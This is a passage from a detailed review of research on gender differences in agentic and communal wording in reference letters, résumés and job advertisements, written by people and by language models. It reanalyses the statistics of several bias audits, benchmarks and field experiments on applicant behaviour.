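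Women may also receive less feedback. *Who gets feedback who gives it*, from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, summarizes a study in which women were less likely than men to receive meaningful evaluations, whether their supervisor was a woman or a man. Like the letters of minimal assurance, such reviews could put women at a disadvantage even if they contain no stereotyped words.

### Why the results differ

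The studies that measured agency and communion in letters give a fairly consistent picture, apart from one sample.

| Letters | Number | More agentic words for men | More communal words for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 1998–2006 | 624 | Yes for adjectives, no for the broader index | Yes |
| Psychology and sociology, 2011–2017 | 1,045 | No | No |
| Particle physics, 2011–2017 | 1,161 | No | No |
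| Cardiothoracic surgery, 2015–2020 | 1,707 | No | No |
| Neurology, 2021–2022 | 431 | No | No |

The only sample with a clear gap is also the oldest, so writers may have begun to stereotype less or choose their words more carefully. Rana and colleagues note that neurologists now have published advice on avoiding biased language in letters. But the older and newer letters come from different departments, and Schmader and colleagues found mostly similarities as early as 2007. Separating a change over time from a difference between departments would require old and new letters from the same department.

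Feldman and colleagues suggest that working with more women may protect a field against bias. The table doesn't support this very well. Women made up 46% of the applicants in the older psychology sample, where the gap appeared, but only 16% of the particle physicists and 27% of the surgeons, where it did not.

Different word lists can produce different results from the same letters. Madera and colleagues counted "intellectual" as agentic, while Eberhardt and colleagues counted it as a sign of ability. Hane and colleagues counted "teach" as an agentic or ability word, while Rana and colleagues counted it as an extracurricular activity. As with the job advertisements discussed earlier, two studies may disagree because they used the same name for different measures.

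All of these lists also miss many words. More than three-quarters of the vocabulary in the letters Bernstein and colleagues studied was on none of their lists. Reading the letters, they found that some female social scientists described male applicants as "lovable" or "adorable". They also searched for gendered words without a fixed list, and found differences that favored women in social science and men in physics.

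The medical faculty letters averaged about 250 words and the economics letters nearly 1,100. A gap of one word in a thousand is only a quarter of a word in the shorter letters, where a missing description of someone's research is likely to matter more. Standardized forms do not necessarily remove gender differences. Rana and colleagues cite an analysis of neurosurgery forms in which women still received more letters of minimal assurance in the written sections.

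Women and men who apply for the same job may differ in ways that a letter should mention. Adjusting for publications helps, but publication counts are a poor measure of how someone treats colleagues. Comparing letters by the same writer, as Eberhardt and colleagues did, removes differences between writers but not between applicants, so a professor who calls more of his female than male students hardworking may be describing them accurately.

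### The human baseline for a model

The best human baseline for the gender gap in agentic and communal wording in reference letters is close to zero. The older psychology letters suggest an upper figure of about one word in a thousand for each type of adjective. A model with a clearly larger gap would do worse than most of the human writers in these studies. Researchers should not excuse a model's strongly gendered letters by assuming that people write the same way.

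Model-written and human-written letters have to be compared on the same measure. A researcher who scores a model's letters with a classifier cannot compare the result with a word-count percentage from 2009. Both sets of letters should be for similar jobs and of similar length, and the human ones should be recent. The measure should also cover effort, ability, doubt raisers and details of the person's work, because human letters sometimes differ by gender on these even when agentic and communal wording is balanced.

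Tests of models and studies of human letters measure different things. When a model writes from counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the person's gender, any consistent difference comes from the model. Human letters describe different people, so part of the gap may be accurate. A fairer comparison would give human writers the same pairs, with each writer seeing only one version. A model that receives identical facts should show no gap, even if human writers do.

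A gap as large as the one in human-written letters could also matter more if it came from a model. The economics applicants had about three letters each, usually from different people, so one writer's habits might offset another's. If all three writers used the same model, every letter could have the same slant.

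## Letters, evaluations and applications written by language models

In the newest direct test of reference letters, ChatGPT-5.0 used agentic and communal words about equally often for women and men. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026), Mao, Glenn and colleagues wrote 30 requests for letters to orthopedic surgery residency programs, each describing a different relationship between an applicant and a mentor. In October 2025 they gave the model every request twice, once for "Hannah" with female pronouns and once for "Eric" with male ones. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's, while communal words made up 0.88% of his and 0.86% of hers. Neither difference was close to significant.

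With only 30 pairs, the test could miss a gap that matters. The reported p-values imply that the results are consistent with a range from about 0.2 percentage points more agentic wording for Hannah to 0.3 points more for Eric. A difference of 0.3 points is roughly one word in a 300-word letter. The psychology letters that people wrote between 1998 and 2006 differed by about 0.1 points, so ChatGPT could be no better than those writers and this test would probably have missed it.

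Mao and colleagues did find differences in other kinds of words. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns, more auxiliary verbs such as "could", and more words about communication. When they repeated the test with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared, but letters about women now had more "prosocial" words such as "loyal" (3.27% against 2.79%). The separate list of communal words again showed no difference. Across the two runs they made about 60 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they found four, so their conclusion that ChatGPT's letters contain "systematic" gender differences seems too strong.

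Language models can save letter writers time and also produce letters that readers rate more highly. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, experienced faculty gave AI-written residency letters an average of 4.14 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.29. The human-written letters scored much lower for weaker students than for stronger ones (2.85 against 3.63), while the AI-written letters scored about the same for both (4.17 and 4.13). If a model praises everybody in the same polished way, its letters may show little gender gap, but they also give a selection committee less information.

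### Career plans and résumés

*Contaminated Collaboration* tested a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used Wan and Chang's sentence classifier instead of a word list. The model wrote 1,600 career plans from four short student biographies, with only the name and pronouns changed between versions of each biography. Under a neutral instruction, 61.0% of sentences about men and 59.1% of sentences about women were agentic. The gap of 1.9 percentage points was not significant, and with 400 plans per gender, a gap much above 4 points is unlikely.

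However, the neutral instruction told Llama 3.3 to rely on each person's demonstrated experience and not to invoke gender stereotypes, so the result doesn't show what the model does without such guidance. The other half of the essays followed an instruction that steered women and men toward stereotypical careers. In those essays, the gap grew to 34 points because the agentic share for women fell from 59.1% to 28.8%, while the share for men barely changed.

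The researchers then asked 123 students to write the same kind of essay. The gap was 11.7 points for students working without AI, 3.2 points for those using the neutral model, and 24.2 points for those using the biased model. Each group had only about 20 essays per gender, too few to establish that the neutral model reduced the students' own gap. The biased model's effect was much clearer. Although the students wrote the final text themselves and could ignore the model's suggestions, much of its slant ended up in their essays.

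In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company and paired each with 40 German and Turkish names. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Qwen 3 then wrote a German résumé for every combination. The researchers counted agentic and communal words from German word lists and found no consistent gender difference across the models.

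They next removed the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether each résumé had been written for a male or a female name. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most predictive word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini used "Fachmann" more often and Gemini used "Profi" more often.

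This pattern probably has more to do with German grammar than with beliefs about women, since "Fachmann" is a common word and its feminine counterpart is much rarer. The only clue that fits the agentic stereotype was in Qwen's résumés, which used "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) more often for men. But even a harmless clue lets screening software work out an applicant's gender after a recruiter has deleted the name, so equal agency scores don't mean that the texts are interchangeable.

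### The first audits

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) first gave ChatGPT bare requests, such as one for a letter about Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at UCLA. The requests included almost no other details, so ChatGPT had to make up the students' personalities. In the 120 letters it wrote, agentic words were more common for men (odds ratio 1.18) and communal words were more common for women (odds ratio 0.91). It described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader".

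In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues gave the models facts from Wikipedia biographies, with a female and a male version of each, and collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an early open model. They used a classifier to identify agentic sentences, which made up a larger share of the letters for men (*t* = 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca).

A *t* statistic measures how clearly a difference stands out from chance, and it grows with the number of letters, so these very large values do not necessarily mean a large difference. If half the letters were about men and half about women, both values correspond to a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen letter for a man would then be more agentic than one for a woman about 58% of the time.

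The true difference may have been larger, because the classifier was only 66.49% accurate when Wan and Chang later tested it on their own labeled sentences. If its errors were random, it would have recorded about a third of any real difference (2 × 0.6649 − 1 ≈ 0.33), since many of the errors would cancel out. If its errors depended on the candidate's pronouns, they could instead have exaggerated the difference.

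Wan and colleagues also studied details that the models invented. They counted a sentence as invented if it did not follow from the biography, as judged by a language model trained for that kind of task. In ChatGPT's letters, the invented sentences about women were significantly less agentic than the letters as a whole. One woman had an "easygoing nature", while the man with the same biography had "natural talent". Wan and colleagues conclude that invention amplifies the bias.

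The statistics don't show that invented sentences amplify the gender gap in agency. For women, the researchers tested whether invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letter, but for men they tested only whether invented sentences were more agentic. The p-value for men was 1.00 for both models. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the difference runs strongly the other way, so invented sentences were less agentic for men too. This makes sense, because a closing remark such as "he is a joy to work with" rarely follows from a biography. To show amplification, the researchers would need a wider gap between men and women in the invented sentences than in the sentences based on the biography.

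Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found that the direction of the agency gap depended on the request. The study used 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5, most of them for 100 historically male and 100 historically female names. The requests gave only a name and a purpose, such as a research position or an award. On four of the six requests, letters for women had more communal words or more of the words that letter-writing advice warns against, such as "hardworking".

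The gender difference in agentic words, by contrast, varied with the award or position. Women's letters contained fewer agentic words than men's for an "early career award" and a "kind colleague award", but more for longer versions of the same two awards. Letters for the research positions showed no difference. Even for a "hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year", women's letters contained more agentic words.

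The choice of names also mattered. Across 200 names, the request about an early career award produced letters that were more agentic for men than for women. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated that request 100 times each for "Mary" and "James", Mary's letters were both more agentic and more communal than James's. A test that uses only two names, as the main test of ChatGPT-5.0 did with Hannah and Eric, may partly measure what the model associates with those names.

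### Biographies, letters and professor reviews in LABE

Wan and Chang's benchmark, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), also uses bare requests, with 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for professor reviews. Each request states the person's name, race and gender. The biographies and letters cover five ages and twelve occupations, which include chef, dancer and podcaster but not nurse, engineer or manager. Few employers would ask for a letter about "a 30 year old Black female chef", so the benchmark is more useful for studying a model's associations than for predicting what an ordinary user receives.

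Wan and Chang score each text by its "ratio gap", the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Because their classifier labels every sentence as one or the other, this equals

$$G = 2a - 100$$

where *a* is the percentage of agentic sentences. Any difference in *G* between men and women is therefore twice the difference in the share of agentic sentences. The table halves their published figures so that they are on the same scale as the career plans above.

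| Extra agentic sentences for men (percentage points) | People | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Reference letters | not measured | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than people in all three kinds of text, but only the professor reviews clearly support this. For biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than human writers, although part of the human gap may reflect real differences between careers.

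The stand-in for human-written letters was a set that Wan and colleagues' models wrote from Wikipedia biographies. Its gap of 2.3 points is more useful for comparing two kinds of request than as a measure of human writing. Letters based on a detailed biography had about half the gap of letters based on a bare description, as one would expect if models fill in missing information with stereotypes. However, the two sets also describe different people and come from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

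The result for professor reviews is the most relevant to workplace evaluations, but its human baseline, about 2,070 RateMyProfessor reviews of men and 450 of women, has weaknesses. The average gender difference is near zero, but departments differ widely. In accounting, reviews of men had 22 points more agentic sentences than reviews of women, while in fine arts reviews of women had 10 points more. These departments had only 20 and 35 reviews of women, so much of the variation is probably noise. Real students also write about particular lectures and exams, whereas the models received only a name, a race, a gender and a department.

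Race also affected the results. ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote the least agentic reviews for Black professors, especially Black women. Men got more agentic text than women in every racial group, but the gap varied. In Mistral's letters, it was 5.4 points for Asian candidates and 2.2 points for Black candidates. An audit that uses only names common among white Americans cannot detect such differences.

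### Telling a model to be fair

Wan and Chang also added a sentence to each request telling the model to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They report that this often made the bias worse. Their overall bias score, which combines differences by gender, by race and by both together, rose in five of the nine combinations of model and text type.

The instruction worked better for gender alone, reducing the differences in seven of the nine combinations. In ChatGPT's reference letters, the gap shrank from 4.7 points to about 1.3. A user could not have predicted the two failures, both with Mistral, whose gap in professor reviews grew from about 4 points to about 8.

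Wan and Chang's score can also make an overcorrection look like an improvement. It is the variance of the ratio gap between groups, which squares each difference and so ignores its direction. ChatGPT's reviews of white professors went from 2.8 points more agentic sentences for men without the instruction to 8.4 points more for women with it, but the gender variance for all of its professor reviews fell from 22.25 to 15.50.

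The wording of the instruction may be part of the problem. "Language agency" is a technical term, and a model writing a single letter has no second letter to compare it with. The neutral instruction in *Contaminated Collaboration* was more concrete, but there was no comparison run, so it may not have caused the small gap.

### Why the newer results look better

The early ChatGPT results are a poor guide to current models. Kaplan and colleagues and Wan and Chang both tested GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 favored men when screening résumés, while every later model it tested favored women or showed no gap. Screening résumés is a different task from writing letters, but this finding suggests that the gender associations of one generation of models can disappear or reverse in the next.

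Differences in measurement explain at most part of the change. Word lists might have missed a gap in ChatGPT-5.0's letters that a sentence classifier would find, but the career plans showed only a small gap on the same classifier that found larger ones in LABE. The newer tests also gave the models more information, such as a biography or a job-matching profile, and two of them used careful instructions or unusually small samples. Better models and better requests may both have contributed.

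A good result for ChatGPT is also weak evidence about its competitors. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten recent models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild and asked each model to imagine the writer. Some phrases mentioned dolls or being caring, and others mentioned action figures or being tough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 assigned masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, although Claude's result was no longer significant without the control phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and Qwen3.6 never assigned a masculine phrase to a girl. The other five, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant asymmetry.

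Imagining a child is a very different task from evaluating a surgeon, so these results don't predict which company's models will write letters with a gender gap. But they show that current models have quite different gender associations. An employer that switches models therefore needs a new audit, even if both models are recent.

### Messages to women and applications by women

Models that describe women and men in similar terms may still write differently to them. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* found a stereotyped pattern in all 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When asked to write a message inviting a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 told a brother that it would be a "game-changer" for their careers and told a sister that it would let them spend "quality time together". The same 70-billion-parameter model wrote nearly balanced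 career plans when given a neutral instruction.

GPT-5 also had a larger overall gender difference in these messages than the older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't always have smaller differences. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in three models. Messages to men used more assertive words such as "must" and "definitely", but the choice between high-agency and low-agency verbs was less consistent. These studies suggest that a model that writes a balanced letter may still have stereotypes but not use them when the request contains better information about the person.

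People often ask a model to write their own job applications, so the model can respond to how the applicant writes. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for workplace documents, including 200 for job applications, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). The other version was direct and used "I".

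The version of the request with features more common among women generally led to plainer text with shorter words. For job applications, this pattern appeared in GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama but not in Mistral. GPT-4's applications were also less formal. The complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the answer, so it does not fully account for the differences.

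By contrast, GPT-4's answers did not differ in politeness or in "clout", a word-based score for confidence and social authority. Clout is the closest of these measures to agency, so the experiment provides no evidence that women's phrasing leads to less assertive applications. Adding a female or male name as a signature had almost no effect on the answers. A standard audit that swaps names would therefore have missed the differences in plainness and formality.

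These differences may not harm applicants. A more readable cover letter could be a better one, and Van Koevering and Field did not ask recruiters to judge the letters. Part of the measured difference may also come from text that an employer would not read. In their example, when the request began "Let's compose an email together", the model opened with a chatty offer of help before the draft, and the scores may have included such openings.

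The rewritten requests probably exaggerate the effect as well, because they combined several features that are each uncommon. In the collection the requests came from, hedges appeared in about 5% of full-sentence requests and tag questions in fewer than 1%. Many women write direct requests and many men hedge, and the model responds to the phrasing whoever wrote it.

### Whether reward preferences explain the audits

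A model's overall level of agentic language differs from its agency gap. In the RateMyProfessor sample, about 79% of sentences are agentic for both women and men, so the level is high and the gap is tiny. The human-written biographies have a lower level, at 69% for men and 64% for women, but a wider gap. Under the neutral instruction, Llama 3.3 recommended a male-dominated occupation in 67.5% of the career plans for both men and women. A reward model that favors agentic words could raise any of these levels without creating a gap.

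The audits are hard to connect with the one-word test of reward models. Llama 3 had the highest overall bias score in LABE, and Llama-based reward models rank agentic words higher than Gemma-based ones do, but these results don't show that one caused the other. Llama 3's score comes largely from differences by race and from the professor reviews. On gender alone, Mistral's average was slightly higher. LABE also includes no Gemma model for comparison. Developers other than Meta built the Llama-based reward models in the one-word test, and the reward models that Meta and OpenAI used to train their own chat models are not public.

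In Kaplan and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-3.5 favored men on some requests and women on others. This rules out the simplest account, in which one uniform preference acts on one fixed stereotype. In theory, a uniform preference leaves the odds ratio for each request unchanged, so it cannot turn a gap that favors men into one that favors women. Either the model already favored different genders on different requests before reward training, or the reward depended on both gender and the request. Finding out which would require access to earlier versions of the model and to its reward model.

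Training could explain the smaller gaps in newer models in at least two ways. Strong pressure toward a uniform agentic style would make letters for women and men more alike, much as the AI-written residency letters scored the same for weak and strong students. Developers may also have trained their models specifically to avoid stereotypes. Either would produce similar letters for Hannah and Eric, so researchers cannot use the letters alone to distinguish the two explanations.

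In *Contaminated Collaboration*, switching from the neutral to the biased instruction raised the odds ratio for agentic sentences from about 1.1 to 4.2 without any change to the model. To cause the same increase through training, a gender-dependent reward would have to favor agentic sentences for men over women by an extra 1.4β, more than four times the difference in the invented example used earlier. Companies that build writing tools add their own hidden instructions to a user's request, so an audit of the model without those instructions could miss most of the gender gap in the letters candidates receive.

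## Job advertisements written by people and by models

A job advertisement describes a job rather than a candidate, so it cannot have an agency gap, and auditors cannot test it by swapping "Hannah" for "Eric". If its wording affects women and men differently, it does so mainly by influencing whether they apply.

A uniform preference for agentic wording could matter more in job advertisements than in reference letters. If training adds "decisive" to every letter, women get the word as well as men, but adding it to every advertisement may lead more women than men to conclude that the job is not for them. This can happen even without a gender stereotype in the policy, provided that its advertisements become more agentic and that agentic wording puts off women more than men.

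### Masculine words and the appeal of a job

The idea that the wording of job advertisements puts women off comes largely from Gaucher and colleagues. Their first study covered 493 online advertisements for 11 occupations, from plumbers (1% women) to administrative assistants (97% women). Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% for female-dominated ones, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. In 3,640 advertisements for student placements at a Canadian university, the figures were 1.12% for mostly male faculties and 0.91% for mostly female ones, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample.

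In a 200-word advertisement, the larger of these gaps is about half a word. Some of it may come from describing the work, since "analy*" is on the masculine list and engineers do a lot of analysis.

Gaucher and colleagues see the lack of a difference in feminine words as evidence against social role theory, which predicts more feminine wording in ads for female-dominated jobs. They prefer social dominance theory, in which institutions keep lower-status groups out of positions that higher-status groups hold. The evidence for choosing between the theories is weak. In the online sample, feminine words were slightly more common in ads for female-dominated jobs (0.67% against 0.57%), as social role theory predicts, but the sample may have been too small to confirm the difference.

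Gaucher and colleagues tested whether readers respond to the wording by writing masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six jobs. In the advertisement for a nursing job, the masculine wording was "superior medical treatment" and the feminine wording was care that was "sympathetic to the needs of our patients". Students guessed that women held 43% of the jobs with masculine wording and 49% of those with feminine wording.

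In the next experiment, 63 women rated the appeal of the masculine versions at 4.16 on a seven-point scale and the feminine versions at 4.50. The 33 men rated the masculine versions higher (4.61, against 4.22 for the feminine versions), but the difference was not significant. Another 118 women each read one version of an advertisement for a real estate agent. Those who read the masculine version rated it at 3.86, and those who read the feminine version rated it at 4.34. Women who read the masculine version expected to fit in less well but felt just as able to do the job, so the wording seems to affect women's sense of belonging more than their confidence in their skills.

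However, these advertisements contained far more gendered language than real ones. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions and almost none of the feminine versions. That difference is about 30 times the gap between real advertisements for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. If appeal changed in proportion to wording, the gap between real advertisements would lower a job's appeal to women by less than 0.02 points on the seven-point scale. A few striking words could have a larger effect, but the experiments did not include small changes. They also had no neutral version, so the effect of removing masculine words cannot be separated from that of adding feminine ones.

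### Whether wording changes who applies

The largest test with real job seekers found that gendered wording had almost no effect on who inquired about a job. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) combined a field experiment with records from a recruiting website, which covered 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. When a posting's wording was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that an inquiry came from a woman was 0.3% higher. If women normally sent 40% of the inquiries, their share would rise to about 40.1%, or to 40.3% if the figure means percentage points.

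In the experiment, about 1,500 people who had clicked to learn more about a part-time research job read a masculine, feminine or neutral description of it. The wording had no significant effect on how likely women were to apply. But if half of these people were women, only about 250 women read each version, and a test of that size would probably miss a difference of five percentage points. MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior* reports that the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. People looking for a side job may care less about fitting in than people choosing a career.

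In *A fair hiring hack*, Kang and He found a larger effect for a single job. A Canadian investment firm advertised the same entry-level position roughly every month, and in January 2019 it switched to a version with gender-neutral synonyms, such as "interest in capital markets" for "passion for capital markets". Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.60%, a change only slightly larger than one standard deviation in Gaucher and colleagues' samples. The proportion of women among applicants immediately rose by about "four per cent" and stayed higher for the next ten months.

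A rise of four percentage points would be much larger here than a rise of 4%. Women were about a fifth of the applicants, so a rise of four percentage points would take their share from 20% to 24%. Women's application rate would have to grow by about 26% relative to men's to produce that change. A 4% increase in the share would take it only to 20.8%, which would require relative growth of about 5%.

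Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, consider the use of live postings a major strength of this research because laboratory effects do not always hold up elsewhere. But the firm did not randomize the two versions, so other changes in its recruiting or reputation could also have affected the before-and-after comparison of one advertisement. The rise was immediate, so a slow trend is unlikely to explain it, but another change made at about the same time could.

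Kang and He also randomly assigned 790 people to read the old or the new version. Among those with experience in male-dominated industries, the new version appealed more to women who identified strongly with their gender and to men who identified weakly with theirs. It made no difference to women who identified weakly with their gender. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* describes an earlier version of the research, in which women were more likely to apply regardless of how strongly they identified with their gender. The result for men looks more reliable because it appears in both versions of the research. It also means that masculine wording may deter some men from applying.

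Simple correlations between wording and applicants look stronger. In Kang and He's earlier analysis of a different Canadian company, women made up 41% of applicants for advertisements with below-average masculine wording and 34% for those with above-average masculine wording. But those advertisements were for different jobs, and *Language in job advertisements*, a study of 28.6 million UK advertisements, found that wording and the makeup of the workforce influence each other. *Words Matter* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2021) found that Indian advertisements whose text implied a preference for women drew more women but also offered lower pay. An employer who copied the wording of such advertisements would not necessarily attract the same applicants.

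Other changes to an advertisement's language may also affect who applies. In German, most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, and Mihaljević and colleagues cite research in which both women and men were more likely to apply when an advertisement used both forms. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, who study gender-fair language in recruitment, conclude that changing three characters can meaningfully expand the applicant pool when people's existing beliefs have room to change. But using a title that openly includes women sends a much clearer signal than replacing "ambitious" with "motivated", so these findings are weak evidence about agentic wording.

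### What a modest effect would do to an applicant pool

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an advertisement normally attracts 400 women and 600 men. More agentic wording makes women 5% less likely to apply and has no effect on men. The pool now has 380 women and 600 men, so the share of women falls from 40% to 38.8%. In general, if *s* is the share of women before the change and *s*′ the share afterward,

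$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = k\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where *k* is the factor by which the wording changes women's application rate, divided by the same factor for men. Here *k* is 0.95.

An employer making ten hires would not notice this. Across 10,000 hires from such pools, employers who hired women in proportion to their share of applicants would hire about 120 fewer women. An effect as small as the one in Castilla and Rho's records would mean about 12 to 30 fewer. The actual number also depends on which women stay away, and would be smaller if most of them would not have been hired anyway.

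The calculation treats each advertisement separately, but a popular language model could change thousands at once. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023) found that gender-neutral grammar in Spanish advertisements attracted more women only when few other advertisements had also changed. An advertisement may gain applicants partly by standing out. If agentic wording works the same way, tests of a single advertisement overstate the effect of every employer using the same model, because a woman who dislikes the wording would have few differently worded advertisements to choose from.

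### Software that checks advertisements

Several companies sell software that flags gendered words in job advertisements, and some of it suggests replacements. Mihaljević and colleagues compared four German tools: FührMINT, a free tool from the Technical University of Munich; the commercial products BetterAds and 100W; and Stafff, which has since left the market. The table shows how each tool rated the 86,132 advertisements that all four processed.

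| Share of advertisements rated | FührMINT | BetterAds | 100W | Stafff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 74% | 12% | 16% | 34% |
| Masculine | 17% | 82% | 82% | 44% |
| Neutral | 9% | 6% | 2% | 22% |

All four tools gave the same rating to only 11.6% of the advertisements. If each tool had assigned ratings at random in the proportions shown in the table, all four would have agreed on about 5%. The tools agreed somewhat more often when judging which of two advertisements was more masculine, but all four agreed on just 26% of the pairs.

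The word lists explain part of the disagreement. BetterAds treats "Teamfähigkeit" (ability to work in a team) as masculine, while FührMINT and 100W treat it as feminine. Mihaljević and colleagues found only 40 words that all four tools put in the same category, most of them adjectives such as "caring" and "dominant".

The ratings also depend on the cutoffs. 100W rates an advertisement as masculine unless feminine expressions clearly dominate, even when it finds no gendered words. If it only compared the number of feminine and masculine expressions, about half the advertisements it rates as masculine would be rated feminine.

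The tools agree better about large groups of advertisements. Mihaljević and colleagues compared three of the tools by type of job. All three found feminine wording unusually common in health and social care, and rated leadership jobs as masculine more often than other jobs. Such a tool could therefore help a researcher compare thousands of advertisements, but its rating of a single advertisement depends heavily on who built the tool.

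None of this shows which tool is right, because there is no standard collection of advertisements with known effects on applicants. The makers of BetterAds promise up to 75% more clicks on the "apply" button, and Johnson & Johnson credited Textio, an American tool, with a 9% increase in female applicants. But Mihaljević and colleagues found no independent studies confirming such effects in practice.

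### Advertisements written by language models

Published counts of agentic and communal words in model-written job advertisements are hard to find, so claims about how reward training affects them still rest mostly on theory. Suppose a model starts with the rates of masculine words that Gaucher and colleagues found in online advertisements, and a uniform preference doubles the odds of each such word. The rate would rise from 0.97% to about 1.9% for male-dominated jobs and from 0.70% to about 1.4% for female-dominated jobs. Because both rates start low, doubling the odds nearly doubles the gap as well, from about half a word per 200-word advertisement to about one word.

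For the male-dominated jobs, this would add about as much masculine wording as the investment firm removed. Doubling the odds requires a reward advantage of about 0.7β per word, which is a lot for a reward model that scores the advertisement as a whole. A reward model that slightly favors agentic language would probably have a much smaller effect.

A communal preference could also disadvantage some women. Gaucher and colleagues warn that feminine wording may attract more women but add an unstated requirement for warmth, which could count against agentic women once they apply.

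Testing whether reward training changes the wording of job advertisements would require a different design from the audits of letters. A researcher could take the duties, pay and hours from several hundred real advertisements, have a model write new ones from those facts before and after reward training, and count the agentic and communal words in each set. The original advertisements would provide a human baseline for the same jobs. Measuring the effect on applicants would require a field experiment.

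### Models that choose a candidate from an advertisement

Agentic wording could also affect women after they apply, if an employer uses a language model for screening. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six small open-weight models 332,044 real postings from an Indian government job site. For each posting, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The researchers then repeated the test with the candidates in the opposite order.

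| Share of choices that went to "Ms. X" | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models tend to favor men, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Three of the six models chose the woman more often in the original order, and four did in the reversed order. Ministral's choices depended almost entirely on the order. Results in the one-word test also didn't group by model family, since Llama 3 was much closer to Gemma 2 than to Llama 3.1.

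The researchers examined wording more closely with Llama 3.1, whose overall rate of choosing the woman hardly changed with the order of the candidates. The words in a posting explained about half of the variation in the model's probability of choosing the woman. The model was more likely to choose the woman when a posting used words about empathy and honesty, and the man when it used words about aggression and supervision.

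Broad categories of words had small effects. A posting with one standard deviation more words about helping others raised the probability that the model chose the woman by 0.7 percentage points, and a similar increase in words about power lowered it by 0.6 points. Words about money (1.3 points) and technology (1.1 points) lowered it more, although these are closer to a job's subject matter than to agency. An ordinary change in wording would therefore rarely reverse the model's choice.

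The model's associations with individual words had little in common with those of employers. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the model's word scores with scores from another Indian job site, which reflect how strongly each word is associated with employers' explicit requests for a woman. The correlation was 9.5%, so one set of scores explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation with words that attract a larger share of female applicants was 15.8%, explaining about 2.5% of the variation.

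Llama 3.1 seems to share employers' ideas about which jobs suit women much more than their associations with particular words. The word comparison is less reliable, because scores for single words are noisy and these came from two different job sites. When the researchers grouped the postings into broad occupations, the correlation between the model's rate of choosing women and employers' explicit requests for women was 84%. Across detailed occupations it was 48%. The model chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs.

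An employer might also test an advertisement by asking models to play applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* includes such a test. Simulated women rated their interest in jobs with agentic wording at 8.35 out of 10 and in jobs with communal wording at 8.47, while simulated men gave 8.46 and 8.22. Neither difference was significant. The ratings lean the same way as those of Gaucher and colleagues' students, but the simulated applicants had no careers at stake and did not have to decide whether to apply.

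## How human and machine readers respond to agentic and communal wording

A gap in wording harms a candidate only if a reader acts on it, whether that reader is a manager who dislikes assertive women or a language model that scores applications before any person sees them. Both respond to agentic wording, but apparently in different ways.

### Human readers and assertive women

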